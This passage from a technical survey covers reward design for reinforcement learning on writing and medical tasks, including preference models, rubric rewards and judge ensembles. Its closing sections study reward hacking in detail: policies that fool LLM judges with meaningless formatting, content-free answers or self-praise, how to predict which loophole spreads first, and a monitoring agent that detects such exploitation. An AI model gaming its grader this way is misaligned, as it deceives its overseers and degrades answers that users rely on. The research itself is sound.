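*STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that gives each story a single score can judge stories well when trained on suitable data. Its benchmark has 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three others, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Language models initially ranked most of the stories, and people then checked the rankings. Several general reward models did worse than guessing, and GPT-4o, the best existing judge, was right 66.3% of the time. Xia and colleagues trained StoryReward, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 100,000 story pairs, and it was right 75.0% of the time.

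They also found that existing reward models did much worse when a person had written the preferred story and language models had written the others. A policy trained on such a reward model would move away from human writing. StoryReward did better on these cases, probably because about 40,000 of its training pairs were built from human-written stories. These pairs assume that human writing, or a continuation guided by it, is better, which Xia and colleagues checked on two samples of 20. Only about 6,000 pairs reflect readers' behaviour, measured by which story had more readers, and a language model chose the preferred story in most of the rest.

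Xia and colleagues tested StoryReward by using it to select stories, without training a policy on it. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, human annotators ranked all 16, and StoryReward and other reward models each selected one. StoryReward's selection ranked below its rivals' in fewer than 30% of cases. This is a mild test because Llama isn't trained against the reward model and so can't learn to exploit it.

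### Taste and constraints together

Many writing tasks involve both taste and firm requirements, such as writing an advertising slogan of at most 15 words. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined a Bradley–Terry score, learned from 200,000 human-labelled pairs, with a pass-or-fail check of the constraints. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote a checklist and went through it. An answer passed only if it met every constraint.

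Adding the two rewards with fixed weights can leave a well-written answer that breaks a rule with a positive advantage. Liao and colleagues instead calculate a penalty for each group that is just large enough to prevent this. For $n$ answers with scores $r_i$, of which $k$ break a constraint, the smallest sufficient penalty is

$$\delta = \frac{n\,(r_{\max}+\gamma)-\sum r_i}{n-k}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the best score among the rule-breaking answers, and γ is how far below the group's average those answers must end up. Suppose two answers that follow the rules score 7 and 4, and one that breaks them scores 8. With γ at 1, the penalty is (3 × 9 − 19) / 2 = 4. This lowers the rule-breaking answer's score from 8 to 4 and makes the group's average 5, so only the answer that scored 7 has a positive advantage.

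The penalty doesn't help if no answer is both good and compliant. If one poor compliant answer scores 2 and two good rule-breaking answers score 8 each, the penalty of 9 lowers the good answers to −1, and training reinforces the poor one. Pyatkin and colleagues' combined reward had the same weakness.

Language models graded most of the results. In the table for Qwen2.5-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 scored the WritingBench answers. The WriteEval score is the share of answers that Claude Opus 4 preferred to the answer human experts had chosen as the best from six strong models.

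| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 6.14 | 3.9% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| Both, with equal weights | 7.13 | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| Both, with the calculated penalty | 7.93 | 11.6% | 86.7% |

Training on constraints alone made the writing worse, although accuracy on another instruction-following benchmark rose from 74.8% to 83.9%. This directly supports the rule's warning about creative work. Training on the writing score alone improved the writing but made the policy follow instructions less well, and its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average.

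The penalty accounts for only part of the result in the last row, because Liao and colleagues also discarded uninformative groups. Without that step, the WritingBench score was 7.34, close to the result with equal weights. When people compared answers to 200 WriteEval prompts, they preferred the full method to the writing score alone in 45.5% of cases and to equal weights in 33.5%. The 72.75% win rate given in the abstract matches neither figure.

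### Results that rest mainly on models' verdicts

In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters to write both long stories and short greetings. Their judge writes criteria for each prompt, then picks the better of two answers. They trained it on about 43,000 preferences between English stories and 6,000 between Chinese greetings. The judge compares each rollout with another sampled from the same group, and the rollout receives a reward of 2 for a win and −2 for a loss.

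The 8B model's WritingBench score rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100. Its share of excellent greetings rose from 68.0% to 93.6%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The greetings came from the same dataset that had trained the judge, and language models did the grading, so the 93.6% may partly measure how well the 8B model learned the preferences in that dataset.

Wei and colleagues used a reward that deducted 5 points for planning a short text or failing to plan a long one. An answer in the wrong mode earned −3 even if it won its comparison, which was less than the −2 for losing in the right mode. They describe the model's ability to tell when a task needs a plan as "emergent", but the reward trained that ability directly.

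Language models and people can judge stories very differently. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write stories, rewarding it with scores that Gemini 3 Flash gave according to written criteria. When the same Gemini model later compared stories, it ranked the trained model above Gemini 3.1 Pro and well above Qwen3.5-27B. Human readers, who didn't know which model had written each story, preferred the trained model to its starting model but rated it only level with Qwen3.5-27B. *Frankentext* (2025) also found that people agreed with each other about stories more than a language model agreed with them, though it used different statistics for the two kinds of agreement.

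### Whether this makes writing verifiable

Jia and colleagues describe their method as turning subjective assessments into verifiable rewards. A program does check whether the judge's verdict on a stored pair of texts matches the recorded choice. But when the policy writes a new story, there is no recorded choice to compare against, so the only way to check the judge's prediction of which of two texts people would prefer is to ask people.

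Comparing two answers to the same prompt makes the reward steadier because it avoids the question of what an 8 out of 10 means. Writing-Zero also avoided the gibberish that the scalar reward produced. But a steady reward can still be wrong. Although the database check also depends on people, an expert can show that a reference query is wrong by pointing to the data. No such evidence can show that a reader was wrong to prefer the duller of two stories. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge reflects the preferences of its particular annotators.

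### Loss of variety

Even a perfect prediction of readers' preferences can be a poor reward. Suppose 60% of readers prefer quiet stories and 40% prefer comic ones, and a GRPO group contains four of each, otherwise equally good. The gap between their Bradley–Terry scores is small, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so quiet stories get an advantage of +1 and comic ones −1, just as they would if 95% of readers preferred quiet stories. Each update makes comic stories rarer, and only the KL penalty counteracts this. Such narrowing does no harm when the task is to write a median function, since one correct version is enough, but a writing assistant that gives everyone the same kind of story fails the readers who prefer another kind.

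*Narrative Flattening* (2026) summarizes studies that found such losses in practice. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the variety of outputs compared with supervised fine-tuning. Hamilton and Mimno traced the names, settings and professions that recur in language models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. Another study attributes much of the loss to annotators' preference for familiar text, a preference that would affect any method that learns from their choices.

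The win rates above can't reveal this problem because they compare one text with another. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that every text can score well while the collection becomes uniform. A developer has to sample many stories for the same prompt and measure how much they differ.

Training doesn't have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the human texts they are meant to match, and that further supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) proposes continuing pretraining on creative texts and then making variety part of the reward.

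### Preference training without new rollouts

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Pyatkin and colleagues compared with GRPO, needs neither a reward model nor fresh answers during training. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the learned score of a text $y$ with

$$s(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where π is the policy's probability for the text, π_ref is the starting model's, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. Raising the probability of the recorded choices then changes the policy directly. For example, if the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred story and halved that of the other, the ratio between them has grown by a factor of four. With β at 0.1, the formula gives the preferred story a 53% chance of being chosen, so training keeps pushing in the same direction.

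DPO takes less compute, and because no judge scores new answers during training, the policy can't learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. But the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes, so they may stop resembling the texts it writes. If the preference data favours familiar writing, DPO also passes that bias on to the policy. One variant, DivPO, counters this by favouring answers that are both good and unusual when it selects the pairs.

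There is little evidence on when DPO is enough for creative writing. Jia, Li, Liao and their colleagues compared their methods with supervised fine-tuning or other online rewards, but not with DPO on the same preferences. The closest comparison is Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment with countable constraints, where GRPO's lead over DPO nearly disappeared on unfamiliar constraints. DPO is a sensible first attempt for a team that already has preference pairs from its own model and wants a modest change in style. Online training needs a judge that stays reliable when the policy is trained against it, and new human readers to confirm the result.

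## Training experiments with rubric rewards

A preference reward combines everything readers like about an answer into a single score whose components nobody can see. With a rubric reward, an LLM judge grades the answer against a written list of criteria. Developers use rubric rewards mainly for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the whole answer but many of its parts are clearly right or wrong.

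### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a user writes, "I mixed bleach and vinegar while cleaning the bathroom and now I can't stop coughing. What should I do?" A developer, or more often a language model, writes criteria for this prompt and gives each a weight:

| Criterion | Weight | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to leave the room and get fresh air | 4 | LLM judge |
| Says when to call a poison line or an ambulance | 3 | LLM judge |
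| Explains that the mixture gives off chlorine gas | 2 | LLM judge |
| Uses no more than 120 words | 1 | Program |

The policy writes a group of answers. The judge takes each answer and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it, while the program counts words. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

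Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. GRPO then compares the rewards within the group as usual. For a group of four:

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All four | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| B | Fresh air, length | 0.5 | −0.16 |
| C | All except fresh air | 0.6 | +0.16 |
| D | Length only | 0.1 | −1.41 |

These four criteria allow 11 different rewards instead of two, so a group of flawed answers can still produce a training signal. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) adds that summing over many criteria averages out the judge's random errors if its errors on different criteria are independent. They often won't be, since a confident tone may inflate the judge's scores on several criteria at once.

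The table also shows a weakness of adding up points. Training reinforces answer C, which never tells the user to leave the room, and discourages answer B, which does.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment, described in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and had language models write a rubric for each from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. For example, in the rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the two criteria with the most weight require the right formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours. Criteria with less weight require the steps of the calculation and a reason for correcting only part of the deficit.

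"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. As a baseline, the same judge graded answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method beat this baseline by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, and 7% on GPQA Diamond, which contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

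The HealthBench result is probably inflated, because the benchmark also grades answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. GPQA avoids this problem because it has fixed answers.

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. It helps to separate the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

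| What the judge saw besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and using one to write the other added 12. Fine-tuning directly on the expert answers gave only 20.4%.

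### How developers make rubrics

The last two rows suggest that a model with a good reference answer can write rubrics about as useful as experts' rubrics. The choice of model matters less. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models of very different sizes led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. Using the same four criteria for every prompt (correct, complete, concise and helpful) led to worse results than using rubrics written for each prompt.

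Changing the rubric's details had little effect. Training with the full rubric gave a score of 37.2%, compared with 38.8% for a version without importance labels and 34.9% for a version with only the essential criteria. The full rubric had scored 35.9% in what appears to be the same set-up, so differences of a point or two are within the noise.

Removing the "pitfalls", which cover common mistakes, changed nothing. Their wording may partly explain this. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls as good behaviour, so that an answer earns points for meeting them. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric reads "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. If the weighted sum treats this as good behaviour, a judge that reads it literally will award points to an answer that leaves out the risks.

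Another way to find criteria is to look at bad answers. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had small models answer each instruction, then asked a larger one to list the ways an answer could fail. They compared this with having the larger model write a checklist directly from the instruction. Policies trained on checklists from flawed answers scored 75.3% on FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, compared with 72.8% for the direct method. On InFoBench, a similar test, the two methods scored the same.

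Viswanathan and colleagues made checklists for 130,000 real user requests. A 72-billion-parameter judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, and they averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They used the totals to choose the better of two answers and trained with DPO instead of GRPO.

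| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge without checklists | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a preference reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist probably explains the difference between the second and fourth rows, since both use the same judge and nearly the same prompt. In one example, the task was to translate a greeting into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a string of fragments in several languages. With a checklist asking whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate translation, the judge gave the correct translation 95 and the fragments 0. The program passed both responses.

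The title is overstated, since the reward model did better on the two benchmarks of general requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. However, checklists were the only method that improved results on every benchmark. Grading with them was slow, taking about four days on eight H100 GPUs. Using five scores per item instead of 25 kept most of the benefit and took less than half the time.

A rubric written before training can't anticipate every fault the policy will develop. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) describe work by Rezaei and others that updates the rubric during training, using pairwise comparisons of answers. Liu and colleagues expect such updates to combine well with better judging, but did not test the combination.

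### Adding up points or giving one grade

A developer can show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single grade instead of adding up separate verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues tried both methods and got the best overall results from the single grade, on a scale of 1 to 10. In the bleach example, a sensible judge would give answer C a low grade for missing the urgent step, whatever else it contained. However, a developer who sees a grade of 3 can't tell which criterion caused it.

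A criterion's weight also doesn't fully determine how much it counts toward the reward. Some developers score a criterion by the judge's confidence in "yes" over "no", because yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this score rises, on average, when an answer meets the criterion. In one dataset, the rise averaged about 22 across criteria, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion whose rise is one standard deviation above the average therefore counts more than twice as much as one whose rise is one standard deviation below, even if both have the same weight.

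Rescaling every criterion to have the same effect lowered the share of groups in perfect order from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it magnified the noise on criteria that the judge could barely assess. Fan and colleagues instead cap how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers. They report that this gave the best WritingBench score among the methods they compared as GRPO rewards.

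Answer C illustrates a more serious problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with a weighted sum and measured the result on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, which are similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is stated clearly.

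| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the weighted sum, the policy wrote answers four times as long as before. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness, which stayed the same when answers were cut by 42%.

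The incentive to name relevant items without analyzing them was present before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Adding the name of a relevant item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

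To fix this, the study groups related criteria and awards a group's points only to answers that meet all of them. If the first two criteria in the bleach example form a group worth 7 points, the rewards for A, B, C and D become 1.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Answer C still ranks above B, but its advantage is now negative, so training reinforces only A, the complete answer.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and giving the whole list a single grade recovered nearly 40%. The version in the last row of the table also adds a failure clause to each group, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the group's points if it applies. Even so, the policy scored far below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. Language models did all the grading, so doctors might judge the size of the loss differently.

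### The same rubric with different judges

Even a well-made rubric depends on the judge that applies it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that compared a weak judge with a panel of stronger models. The weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, and wrongly rejected 6.8% and 4.4%, respectively.

Liu and colleagues tested how such differences affect training. They kept Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics and trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO under five judges, each giving one overall grade. They then combined pairs of judges in several ways.

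| Judge during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers dropped | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 36.4% |

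The policies trained with the best and worst single judges differ by 4.3 points, slightly more than the gain from training with the worst one. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, which probably favoured the policy it had trained. When GLM-5.3-Flash graded the same answers, that policy fell to 30.8%, behind the policy trained with DeepSeek at 33.2%. The last policy in the table still scored highest, at 35.5%.

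Training with most of the judges also made answers much longer. In a separate test on 1,000 prompts, 97% of the answers from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. A length penalty halved the length of answers from the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini without lowering its score.

### Using disagreement between judges

A plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone. Liu and colleagues improved on it with two additions.

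The first uses each judge's confidence. A judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the method calculates an average rating and a variance from the probabilities the judge assigned to all five ratings. It then weights the judge by 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one judge is evenly split between 4 and 5, and the other between 3 and 5. Their average ratings are 4.5 and 4, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.5, so the combined rating is 4.31. A plain average of the two would be 4.25. The weighting changes little here, and more of the benefit may come from fractional ratings, which break ties.

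The second addition drops disputed answers, which are those whose two ratings differ by more than 1.2 points. The method replaces a disputed answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so it has no effect on the update.

Dropping an answer is right when neither judge can be trusted on it, but often one judge was too lenient. One question asked whether a mother's need for bone marrow could override her child's refusal to donate. The rubric required the answer to be no. The policy answered yes, but GPT-4o-mini still gave it 4.99, while a newer DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. The method discarded the answer even though DeepSeek had applied the rubric correctly. In further runs with this pair, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of disputed cases. A constant difference in strictness would do no harm under GRPO, which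 subtracts the group's average, but the method still counts it as disagreement.

The gain of 2.5 points over the best single judge is promising but fragile. On half of the HealthBench prompts, lowering the cut-off from 1.2 points to 1.0 reduced the score from 36.5% to 23.5%, below the untrained model. With whole-number ratings, dropping answers on which the same two judges disagreed gave a score of 29.5%, well below the score with either judge alone. These differences suggest that results vary a lot between training runs, which the HealthBench confidence intervals don't capture because they reflect only the choice of prompts. On GPQA, where Liu and colleagues trained five times per method, the combination scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

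A training run cost $4.46 in fees with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini together, while a run with GPT-4o alone cost $18.42 and produced a weaker policy.

### Which tasks suit a rubric

Medicine and science are the usual examples for rubric rewards because many of their requirements are factual. *PaperGym* (2026) extends the approach to research plans. Rubrics can also supplement a checker. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either type alone.

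*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that rubric rewards worked well for writing but badly for medicine, nearly the reverse of what one would expect if rubrics suit facts better than taste. Two language models compared answers from before and after training without seeing any rubric. They preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs, but the trained model's writing in at least 98%. Training also raised the model's WritingBench score from 49.2 to 64.6.

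This is weaker support for rubrics in creative work than it seems. No people read the texts, and Rajendhran and colleagues' experiment with stories showed how far readers and models can differ. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers also reached 63.9, so reinforcement learning may have added very little. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on HealthBench's medical rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4, but its WritingBench score fell from 4.5 to 4.1. They also planted biases in the judge, and the policy learned to exploit most of them.

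The medical failure suggests that it is more useful to sort tasks by whether each requirement is worth something by itself than by whether they concern fact or taste. A weighted sum assumes that each requirement is. This is roughly true of a research report that has to cover ten studies, since covering eight is better than covering six. It is false for emergency advice, where one omission can make the rest worthless. It is doubtful for the lighthouse story, which could have a vivid setting, a believable keeper and a surprising ending and still not work as a whole.

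### Whether a rubric only moves the subjectivity

A rubric puts the choice of criteria and weights in writing, so a physician can dispute it before training starts. A sceptic can object that this choice is still a matter of opinion, but the rubric makes it visible. The judge also has narrower questions to answer. People may disagree about whether an answer gives good advice, but they will rarely disagree about whether it tells the user to leave the room.

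Gunjal and colleagues found some evidence that narrower questions help. Judges of every size were better at telling physician-approved answers from deliberately worsened ones when they had the rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most. The test was fairly easy because the worsened answers often lacked the kind of detail that a rubric lists.

A better judge can't correct a poor choice of criteria. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with a strong judge whose errors did not grow during training. Models judging without a rubric still preferred the untrained version on 78.4% of prompts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same judge scored the same medical answers against two lists of criteria and found an improvement on one and a large decline on the other. A developer with only the first list would have released the worse model, so it is worth having experts write a second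 list and keeping it out of training.

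## Experiments on models that learn to exploit an LLM judge

A policy trained against an LLM judge can raise its score by improving its answers or by learning what the judge overrates. Only readers could tell the difference with the lighthouse story, but for a school mathematics problem, a program can compare every final answer with the stored one. Researchers can therefore let a judge give the rewards and still track the policy's true accuracy. Developers wouldn't normally need a judge for such problems, but these problems are the best place to measure how far a judge's scores can diverge from true accuracy.

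### A judge in place of the answer key

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with a rule-based reward, then repeated the training with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge of correctness. The judge saw the problem, the right answer and the policy's full response, and gave a score from 1 to 5.

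When the 0.5B policy was trained against the judge, the judge's scores rose sharply, but the policy's accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to add meaningless formatting that caused the judge to misgrade its answers. Its final accuracy was 20.7%, compared with 52.1% for the same model trained with the rule. The 1.5B policy started at 37.5% and rose to 72.9% with the rule, but fell to 1.9% with the judge.

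The judge was given the right answer, so it mostly had to check whether two numbers matched. The 0.5B policy's rise from 3.0% to 20.7% isn't much of a success either, because the same model started at 21% in Mroueh's experiment. Its low starting score here probably reflects answers in the wrong format.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

The audits above showed that judges accept many content-free answers, which make no attempt at the problem. A policy doesn't exploit all of these flaws, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one it would exploit first. For each of 14 kinds of content-free answer, they calculated its exposure before training:

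$$\text{exposure} = N \times f \times a$$

The exposure of a kind of answer is $Nfa$, the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind per training step. $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per step, $f$ is the fraction of those answers that are of this kind, and $a$ is the fraction of these that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a kind that makes up 4% of answers and passes half of the time has an exposure of about 5.1. A kind that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The first kind should therefore spread first, although an answer of the second kind is more likely to fool the judge.

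Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using seven different judges and no KL penalty. Content-free answers took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the kind the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the kind the policy produced most often in only 2.

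All 12 runs used hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. No run showed exploitation on easy problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times, even at exposures up to 9.4. GRPO's advantage formula explains much of this. Early in training on hard problems, the most exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers, so an accepted answer got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. A content-free answer also gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group, which is harder when most of those are right. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

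These runs don't show how often exploitation arises naturally, because Lyu and colleagues seeded the content-free answers. Before GRPO, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with content-free ones. Three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The original policy wrote a content-free answer in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepts every one.

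In a milder test, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two kinds, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the model would exploit one kind, while either the judge's acceptance rate or the policy's production rate predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs. Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin, though the actual start was somewhat earlier than the middle of the predicted range.

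### When the more accurate judge is easier to exploit

Huang and colleagues saw exploitation that nobody had deliberately introduced. They trained a 7B policy on mathematics, using a rule-based matcher and a judge that re-examined only the answers the matcher rejected. In one run the judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as released, and in another it was the same model fine-tuned for the task. On the rejected answers, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge recognized from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%.

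The policy exploited only the fine-tuned judge, by writing content-free answers. After about 450 steps, its reward rose sharply, but its performance as judged by GPT-4o on 1,000 sampled problems per checkpoint did not, and later fell steeply. At its best checkpoint, the policy averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the original judge and 55.0% for the policy trained with the matcher alone.

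Lyu and colleagues compared the same two judges on hard problems, starting from the same seeded policies. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, even though the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's own answers (97.9% vs. 93.3%). Accuracy tests consist mostly of genuine attempts to solve a problem, so a judge can do well on them and still accept answers that no one trying to solve the problem would write.

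The control runs in Lyu and colleagues' experiment showed no exploitation, but they stopped at step 300, and Huang and colleagues' result suggests that it could have appeared later. Exploitation can also appear earlier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that became fixed within about 170 steps. In another experiment they describe, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same content-free phrase.

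### Biases planted in a rubric judge

A judge that applies a rubric can also overrate features of real answers, such as a flattering tone. Wang and colleagues describe its score as a sum:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

In reward hacking, the judge's bias raises a model's score without any improvement in true quality. A developer sees only the total score, so Wang and colleagues built a judge whose bias they could measure separately. Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer against the rubric, and a second call to the same model added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. This bonus was large, since they counted a rubric score above 0.5 as completing the task.

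They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and health prompts, with one planted bias per run. They defined the start of exploitation as the point when two measures had both passed a threshold: the gap between the biased and unbiased scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction-following: first exploited at step | Health: first exploited at step |
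|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | not exploited | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | not exploited |

The policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favored feature tended to appear in good answers. During the first 60 steps, the chosen words and phrases of blessing were about as common in successful answers as in failed ones. The odds of self-praise appearing in a successful answer were about half as high as in a failed one, so ordinary learning initially discouraged it. This pattern is based on six runs, but it held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

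The feature then spread faster when the policy could produce it more easily. In most runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The format spread more slowly, probably because Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time even when told to use it.

The judge's bias toward self-praise lowered scores the most. The model trained with that judge scored about 11 points lower on HealthBench than the one trained with the unbiased judge, and lower than before any training. The other two biases that models exploited on the health prompts lowered scores by 3 to 4 points relative to unbiased training.

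Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that looks for exploitation in training logs without seeing the separate bias score. The agent compares early answers with later ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and tests it by counting. It detected exploitation in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Since all six runs contained exploitation, they can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

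### Rubric judges without planted biases

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that ordinary judges make. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but never supplied the training reward.

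With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and measured how many of them all three panel members rejected:

| Judge during training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
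| gpt-oss-120b | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

These percentages measure errors as a share of new credits. They can rise even if the number of errors stays the same, because genuine new successes become rarer once a policy stops improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects. HealthBench, which uses separate rubrics, provides better evidence of harm in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b improved until the end.

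The judge's errors were less bizarre than accepting answers with no content. In 36% of cases, it gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, and in 35%, for something the answer had only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted something too general or merely related. In the bleach example, a judge might accept "harmful fumes" where the rubric asks for chlorine gas. The proportions of these errors barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the answers that the judge already misread, rather than learned a new exploit.

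A better judge solved only part of the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues had models compare the medical answers without a rubric, the untrained policy usually won. On a 7-point scale, training with gpt-oss-120b improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help explain why, since about 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and only about 9% to checking that a claim was true or that the answer left something out.

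### Choosing a judge that is harder to exploit

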